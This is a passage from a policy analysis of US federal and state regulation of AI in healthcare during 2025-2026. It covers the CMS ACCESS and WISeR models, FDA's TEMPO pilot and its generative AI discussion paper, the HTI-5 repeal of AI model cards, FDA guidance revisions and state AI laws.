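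In 2027, CMS will add conditions such as substance use disorder and the lung disease COPD to ACCESS, according to Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*. NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026) reported in November that patients were getting letters about the model. It is too early for results on patients' health, but CMS plans to publish outcomes, adjusted for how sick the patients were. CMS can also expel organisations that fall short on quality or safety.

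By itself, ACCESS is a payment pilot that relaxes no safety rules. It still encourages the use of AI because its rates are low. Vaidya reported that it pays only $180 to $360 for a patient's first year in a clinical track. Some digital health companies complained about these rates. Harper told Fierce Healthcare that using new technology to cut costs was "almost baked into the payment rate".

CMS announced its WISeR program in June 2025, about four weeks before the Action Plan. In six states, technology companies use AI to review requests for certain services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Only a clinician can refuse a request, and the program excludes emergency care. The companies earn a share of Medicare's savings, which critics say rewards them for refusing care. CMS responds that it also adjusts their pay for quality.

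WISeR isn't a sandbox either, because it adds a check on doctors and relaxes no rules for the AI. No formal evaluation seems to have appeared yet. The statute authorizing both Medicare models requires HHS to evaluate them and publish the results, but HHS has no such duty for TEMPO.

### Links to the plan, and the power to waive rules

HHS does not seem to have presented any of the three programmes as carrying out the plan's sandbox recommendation. The TEMPO notice came out four days after the HHS AI Strategy, but it does not mention the plan or use the word "sandbox".

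The programmes rely on powers that HHS already had. The 2010 health reform law lets the department waive Medicare payment rules to test a model. FDA has no comparable general power to waive its device rules, but the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review the agency's decisions not to enforce them. TEMPO depends on this discretion, which has limits. In 2022, after an earlier pilot called Pre-Cert that assessed software companies more than individual products, FDA concluded that a new approach of that kind would need legislation.

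As of early December 2026, Congress does not seem to have given agencies wider power to waive rules for AI. Senator Ted Cruz proposed such a power in the SANDBOX Act of September 2025, which would let companies apply through the White House science office for two-year waivers of federal rules.

### Whether sandboxes are a good idea

Supporters argue that regulators need evidence before they can write good rules. Harper made a version of this argument, saying existing frameworks "were not written for generative AI in healthcare". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Mak that a long-standing way of regulating need not be permanent. Lexi Reese, a former Google executive, replied that companies don't lack permission to test AI and are "already deploying it without oversight". Reese's point is strong for general chatbots, which many people already ask about their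 health, but weaker for a product like Unpacked, which openly offers treatment and would otherwise need authorisation.

The most serious objection is that patients bear the risk of a product whose benefits FDA hasn't confirmed. TEMPO limits this risk by excluding devices that could cause serious harm and requiring clinician supervision. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* says providers must also get enhanced consent from patients. These are real protections, but they rely on clinicians having time to supervise, and Limbic's business case is that each clinician can look after far more patients.

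TEMPO will also cover at most 40 devices across four clinical areas, too few for FDA to learn much about digital health in general. A single device could still reach thousands of patients, but that alone wouldn't show whether it works. Many people with depression improve without treatment, and in the TEMPO notice, FDA asks for a statistical analysis plan but not a comparison group. Unless companies add one, FDA may struggle to separate a device's effect from ordinary recovery.

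A sandbox can also favour the firms that get in, because they earn Medicare money and gather evidence while competitors wait for authorisation. FDA says it wants manufacturers of all sizes and has set no closing date, which helps. It would help more if the agency published the evidence it used to select each company.

### National standards and productivity

The Action Plan gave the work on standards to NIST, which includes CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. CAISI has concentrated on security. It has tested Chinese models such as DeepSeek's for their abilities and weaknesses, and in early 2026 it began work on standards for AI agents. It also invited organisations in healthcare, finance and education to discuss what keeps them from adopting AI. In December 2025 NIST announced $20 million for two AI centres with the non-profit MITRE, but one is for manufacturing and the other for defending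 critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

This work does not seem to have produced a national standard for health AI so far. HHS has no formal role in it, but FDA can recognise voluntary technical standards, which device makers can then cite in their applications. A good NIST standard could therefore become part of medical regulation without a new rule. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued their own guidance on using AI.

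The plan asked NIST to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic healthcare tasks, but NIST does not seem to have done so. Others have begun to measure it. Researchers at UCLA randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes, which draft notes from a recorded visit, or to no scribe. One scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by almost 10% compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference. This is good evidence, but it covers only one task in one health system.

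### Measuring AI devices in use

An AI device can perform worse after FDA has authorised it, for example because a hospital's patients or scanners change. On September 30, 2025, FDA asked for comments on how to measure how well AI devices perform in everyday use and what should trigger a response. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association recommended closer monitoring for riskier devices and lighter requirements for the rest, and urged FDA to build on its existing framework.

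Hospitals do some of this checking themselves and have asked HHS for help. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres scrutinise their AI tools closely. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but said this was "not always happening". In October 2026 HHS stopped requiring makers of certified health IT to show users AI model cards, which leaves hospitals with less information to check.

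### FDA's paper on generative AI

Generative AI is harder to evaluate, because it produces new text or images and can answer the same question in different ways. On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to regulate devices that use it. The paper names several risks, which Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, summarised:

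- false output that looks authentic
- uncertainty about the limits of what a device is for
- little insight into the models that other companies supply
- performance that declines over time.

FDA usually tests software on a representative sample of inputs. The agency wrote that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for that to be practical.

FDA's discussion paper suggests rating each function on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department carries much more, even though the software only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive.

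Devices would then go through something like a doctor's training. They would first take benchmark tests of safety, clinical skill and reliability, in which sending every patient to the emergency department would count as a failure. FDA would then want confirmation in realistic conditions, and it lists five options, from least to most demanding:

1. run the device on past patients' data
2. run it silently alongside real care, without showing its output to anyone
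3. test it with actors playing patients
4. have clinicians judge its output on real cases
5. run a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

Not every device would need the last of these options. For conversational devices, though, the first two have a weakness, because what the AI says changes what the patient says next.

The most important question is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which would gain from a faster route to market, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch captures only one version of a product. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, noted in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Under TEMPO, FDA already makes it for a few devices.

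FDA also suggests that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models inside many devices, could voluntarily file confidential information about them with the agency. Device makers could then refer to these files in their own applications. This would help when a model changes without the device maker's involvement, but FDA concedes in the paper that developers have limited incentive to disclose.

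The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identified a more basic gap, which is that the FDA's paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions count as medical devices. This may matter more to patients than the testing methods, since ordinary chatbots mostly fall outside the FDA's oversight. Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants greater oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

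Sources disagree about whether FDA has authorised a generative AI device yet. An HHS spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that none of the more than 1,500 authorised devices with AI was a generative AI device. But Innolitics points to UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025 and which uses a language model to talk to patients. The disagreement is probably about what counts as a generative AI device, because UpDoc's model handles the conversation while fixed rules govern the medical decisions.

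FDA linked its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to the administration's wish to get medical products to market faster with AI, but did not mention the Action Plan. The paper is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Comments closed on October 19, 2026. Covington warned that formal policy could take months or years, since FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later. Between the two, FDA made policy through its decisions on individual products, and it may do the same for generative AI with the TEMPO devices.

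## Removing rules that hinder AI in healthcare

A sandbox relaxes a rule for a few products. HHS can also lower a barrier for everyone, and it has four ways to do so:

- Repeal the rule. This is slow, but the change lasts until someone writes a new rule.
- Narrow the rule through guidance, by announcing that it covers less than before or that the agency won't enforce part of it.
- Pay for a use of AI. The rules stay the same, but complying with them becomes worth the trouble.
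- Press states to drop their own rules, for instance by attaching conditions to grants. HHS cannot repeal a state law itself.

### Repeal: HTI-5 and the AI model card

The clearest repeal concerns health record software. ONC's certification programme is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC published its HTI-1 rule in January 2024. From January 2025, the rule required makers of certified health IT to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, such as who built it and how well it performed. ONC calls this list an AI model card. The makers also had to manage the tools' risks.

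In December 2025, ONC proposed a much smaller programme in a rule called HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven, and one of the revisions would have ended the AI model cards. The final rule of October 26, 2026, removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. ONC kept all 13 privacy and security criteria, which it had planned to remove. It also postponed its proposed changes to the rules on information blocking, which forbid software makers and healthcare providers to obstruct the lawful exchange of health data. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, had raised concerns about those changes and welcomed both the rule and the delay.

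The AI model cards did not survive. ONC dropped them completely, together with the duty to manage risks.

The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, with some parts following on January 1, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, counted 13 of the 21 changes as taking effect on the first date, seven on the second and one in 2030. The requirement to provide AI model cards ends on December 28, so developers formally still had to provide them in early December.

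### One sepsis alert, before and after

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Many hospitals use software that checks vital signs and laboratory results in the health record and warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. HTI-5 changes what a hospital can find out about this software if the maker of its certified health record supplies it.

| What the hospital wants to know | On the AI model card | After December 28, 2026 |
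|---|---|---|
| Who built the alert and who paid for it | Developer and source of funding | The seller is obvious; the funding may not be |
| Which patients it is for | Intended use, users and population | Product manuals, if they cover it |
| Where it may fail | Known risks, limits and unsuitable uses | Whatever the vendor discloses |
| What data it learned from | Who was in the data and how well they match the hospital's patients | A contract term, if the hospital negotiates one |
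| Whether it works elsewhere | Outside validation, and who did it | Published studies, if any, or the hospital's own test |
| How accurate and fair it is | Performance figures | The same |
| Who watches it after installation | Schedule for monitoring and updates | The hospital, unless its contract says otherwise |

The card did not guarantee quality, because HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy and let developers mark some items, such as outside validation, as unavailable. Knowing that an item was unavailable could still help a buyer.

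Outside validation can matter a great deal for sepsis alerts. In 2021, before the cards existed, University of Michigan researchers published a test of a sepsis alert from Epic, the largest American maker of hospital records software. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the alert scored 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own material. It missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, although it flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients. Michigan is a large academic centre with the staff to run such a test, but small rural hospitals usually lack that staff.

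### Why ONC dropped the cards

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a physician's blog. Gayed reports that ONC said it had not seen benefits that justified the cost, which fell on a fairly small group of developers. Tom Keane, who heads ONC, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling".

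A large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and check software, rather than clinicians on a ward. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency in its reply but removed the requirement.

The commenters have the stronger argument. Low use at the bedside is a good reason to stop showing the card to busy nurses, but it is weak evidence that buyers don't need the information. HTI-1 didn't require a screen inside the record, since HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists a link to an outside page as one way to comply. ONC could perhaps have resolved most of its objection by having developers publish one card per tool for buyers. Developers would still have had to gather the facts and keep them current, which may account for most of the cost.

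By contrast, ONC kept its privacy and security criteria. Providers had warned that without federal criteria they would have to check for these features themselves, and small and rural providers said they lacked the bargaining power to get them into contracts. Gayed, whose newsletter advises investors on deregulation, defends the different treatment, arguing that security should stay under federal criteria because buyers can't easily verify it, while the market can determine how vendors explain their AI. But hospitals can't easily verify what data a sepsis alert was trained on either, and small hospitals have no more bargaining power over AI than over security.

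Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts, monitor the tools themselves and record how often staff override them. It illustrates why such records matter with WISeR, the Medicare programme in which companies use AI to review treatment requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued and obtained documents showing that CMS had sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and clinicians' reviews raised that to 84%, which means clinicians reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. WISeR's tools are not part of certified health records, so HTI-5 wouldn't have changed this case, but it shows how much outsiders can learn about an AI tool when someone records how often staff override it.

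ONC's point about other regulators is only partly right. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. HTI-5 keeps that duty but removes a standard source of the information hospitals need to fulfil it. FDA regards software that warns of sepsis as a medical device, but hospitals used Epic's sepsis alert for years without FDA authorisation. Many less urgent tools in health records fall outside FDA's review.

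### The $1.55 billion

HHS puts the savings from HTI-5 at $1.55 billion. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) bases this figure on net savings of $108.1 million a year, starting in 2027 and continuing forever, with future savings discounted at 7% a year. The value of such a stream is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, or about $1.54 billion. Roughly half of that comes from savings more than ten years away, when health record software may look very different.

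The estimated total savings also barely changed when ONC cut back its plans. In December 2025, ONC projected savings of $1.53 billion, including $650 million over the first five years, according to Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* (2025). The final rule removes fewer than half as many criteria as the proposal, yet ONC estimates it will save slightly more. Either most of the savings come from changes ONC kept, or ONC changed its calculation. The savings come from less compliance and testing work for developers, so any money hospitals now spend on collecting the same information would reduce the benefit to healthcare as a whole.

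### HTI-5 and the Action Plan

HTI-5 is the kind of change the Action Plan called for from agencies. The statement of purpose in the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), aligns the rule with Executive Order 14192, the deregulation order with the ten-for-one requirement, and Executive Order 14267, which is about rules that limit competition. The statement does not mention the Action Plan.

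ONC does cite AI in its case for the rule. It wants to remove older requirements and build certification around FHIR, a standard that lets different programs exchange health data. It expects this to make room for "super intelligence"-enabled products, using the term that Trump ordered agencies to adopt in September 2026. Such products could combine FHIR with newer standards like the Model Context Protocol, which connects language models to outside data. This benefit is plausible, since an AI tool is of little use to a hospital if it can't read the records. But it is a reason to drop old data formats, and doesn't explain removing the AI model cards.

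### Guidance: what FDA no longer reviews

On January 6, 2026, FDA narrowed its own role by revising two guidance documents, one on software that helps clinicians make decisions and the other on wellness products for consumers. More than nine months later, ONC pointed to FDA as the agency that oversees the safety of algorithms.

Congress decided in 2016 that some decision support software is not a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

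1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision by offering recommendations.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software.

In its 2022 guidance, FDA read the third condition strictly. Software that gave a clinician a list of treatment options could qualify, but software that named a single option generally could not. This encouraged developers to pad their output with unsuitable alternatives. Under the 2026 guidance, FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

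The fourth condition gives developers some reason to explain their tools even without AI model cards, because software that doesn't show the basis for its recommendations is more likely to need FDA review. That incentive is weaker for urgent alerts, such as sepsis warnings. FDA still treats these as devices because it thinks a clinician who has to act within minutes can't properly review the basis for a warning.

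In July 2025, FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which sells a wristband that estimates blood pressure. Whoop considered this a wellness feature, but FDA said that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, which made the feature an unauthorised medical device. Six months later, FDA's revised wellness guidance allowed non-invasive wearables to estimate blood pressure as wellness products. Companies must validate the figures they display, and must not claim that the product diagnoses or treats disease or present it as a substitute for an authorised device.

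This spares companies an expensive application for a low-risk product. But as FDA warned in its letter to Whoop, a wrong reading can have serious consequences. Someone with high blood pressure may see a reassuring number and put off seeing a doctor, despite any disclaimer about diagnosis. Because all this is guidance, a future FDA commissioner could reverse it far more easily than a future head of ONC could bring back the AI model cards.

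### Payment, and what the health sector asked for

Removing a rule does little for an AI tool that nobody will pay for. Medicare mostly pays for clinicians' work and tends to treat software as part of their overheads, so a clinic that buys an AI tool often earns nothing extra by using it. Exceptions include an AI eye examination for people with diabetes, which a primary care office can carry out without an eye specialist and which has had its own billing code since 2021. ACCESS instead pays for patients' health outcomes and lets the care organisation choose its tools.

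On December 19, 2025, three days before ONC proposed HTI-5, HHS announced a request for information on how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. It presented regulation, payment and research as its three main levers, and took comments until February 23, 2026. Its questions included

- what the biggest barriers are to private innovation in AI for healthcare
- which regulations, payment policies or programmes HHS should change first
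- what legal problems, such as liability and privacy, arise with AI that is not a medical device
- how to evaluate AI tools before and after a hospital starts using them
- whether HHS should support private accreditation, certification or testing
- where AI tools have met expectations and where they have disappointed.

On June 25, 2026, HHS officials described the responses to their request for information on AI. The health sector wanted HHS to coordinate its AI strategy across agencies and help organisations introduce AI, govern it and evaluate tools, according to Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*.

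None of those three requests was to remove a rule. The responses therefore fit poorly with the Action Plan's premise that regulation is a large part of what slows healthcare down, though they fit well with the other causes it lists, distrust and a lack of standards. The timing of HTI-5 is also odd, because HHS removed a standard source of information for evaluating AI tools four months after reporting that the sector wanted help with evaluating them.

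FDA later addressed some of the requests in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which deals largely with evaluation, though only for medical devices. HHS does not seem to have presented any payment rule as a response to the consultation.

The White House science office, OSTP, had already made a broader request in September 2025, as the Action Plan recommended. It asked businesses and the public to name federal rules in any sector that hold back AI, and distinguished rules that block AI directly from rules that are unclear or assume a human does the work. Many healthcare payment and licensing rules fall into the second group because they assume that a person examines the patient. The American Hospital Association replied that the government should build on existing frameworks and remove some barriers, including conflicting privacy requirements. It also wanted clinicians to stay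 involved where algorithms affect access to care. OSTP does not seem to have published a resulting list of health rules for agencies to change.

### State rules

States regulate much of healthcare, including medical licensing and many health insurers, and some have begun to regulate healthcare's use of AI. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists there may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. In California, a health insurer may not rely on an algorithm alone to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision.

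The Illinois law shows why federal deregulation may not be enough for a company. Under TEMPO, FDA has agreed not to enforce some of its rules against Limbic's telephone therapy, but Limbic must still follow state law. Its AI sessions would probably be illegal in Illinois even if a clinician supervised them.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and restrict some broadband money for states that have them. It also directed all agencies, including HHS, to review their discretionary grants and decide whether they could attach conditions. The conditions would require states not to pass conflicting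 AI laws or, if they already had one, to agree not to enforce it while they received the money.

The order goes further than the Action Plan, which asked agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national law that would override conflicting state laws. It listed areas that the proposal should exempt, including child safety and states' own use of AI, but the list did not include healthcare in general.

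HHS does not seem to have tied any grant to a state's AI laws by early December 2026, but it has experience with similar conditions. CMS runs a $50 billion rural health programme, which Congress created in July 2025, and scores states' applications partly on their policies. For example, states can gain points for joining agreements that let doctors and nurses work across state lines. CMS could score AI laws the same way if it found the legal authority.

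The main obstacle is HHS's limited authority to put such conditions on grants. The Supreme Court held in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) that conditions on federal money for states must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. An agency also needs a basis in statute to impose them. HHS could fairly easily argue that AI therapy laws are related to a grant for mental health services, but it would find it much harder to justify withholding vaccination money because a state regulates chatbots. HHS also has less leverage than its budget suggests, because the order doesn't cover Medicaid and most NIH grants go to universities and research institutes rather than state governments.
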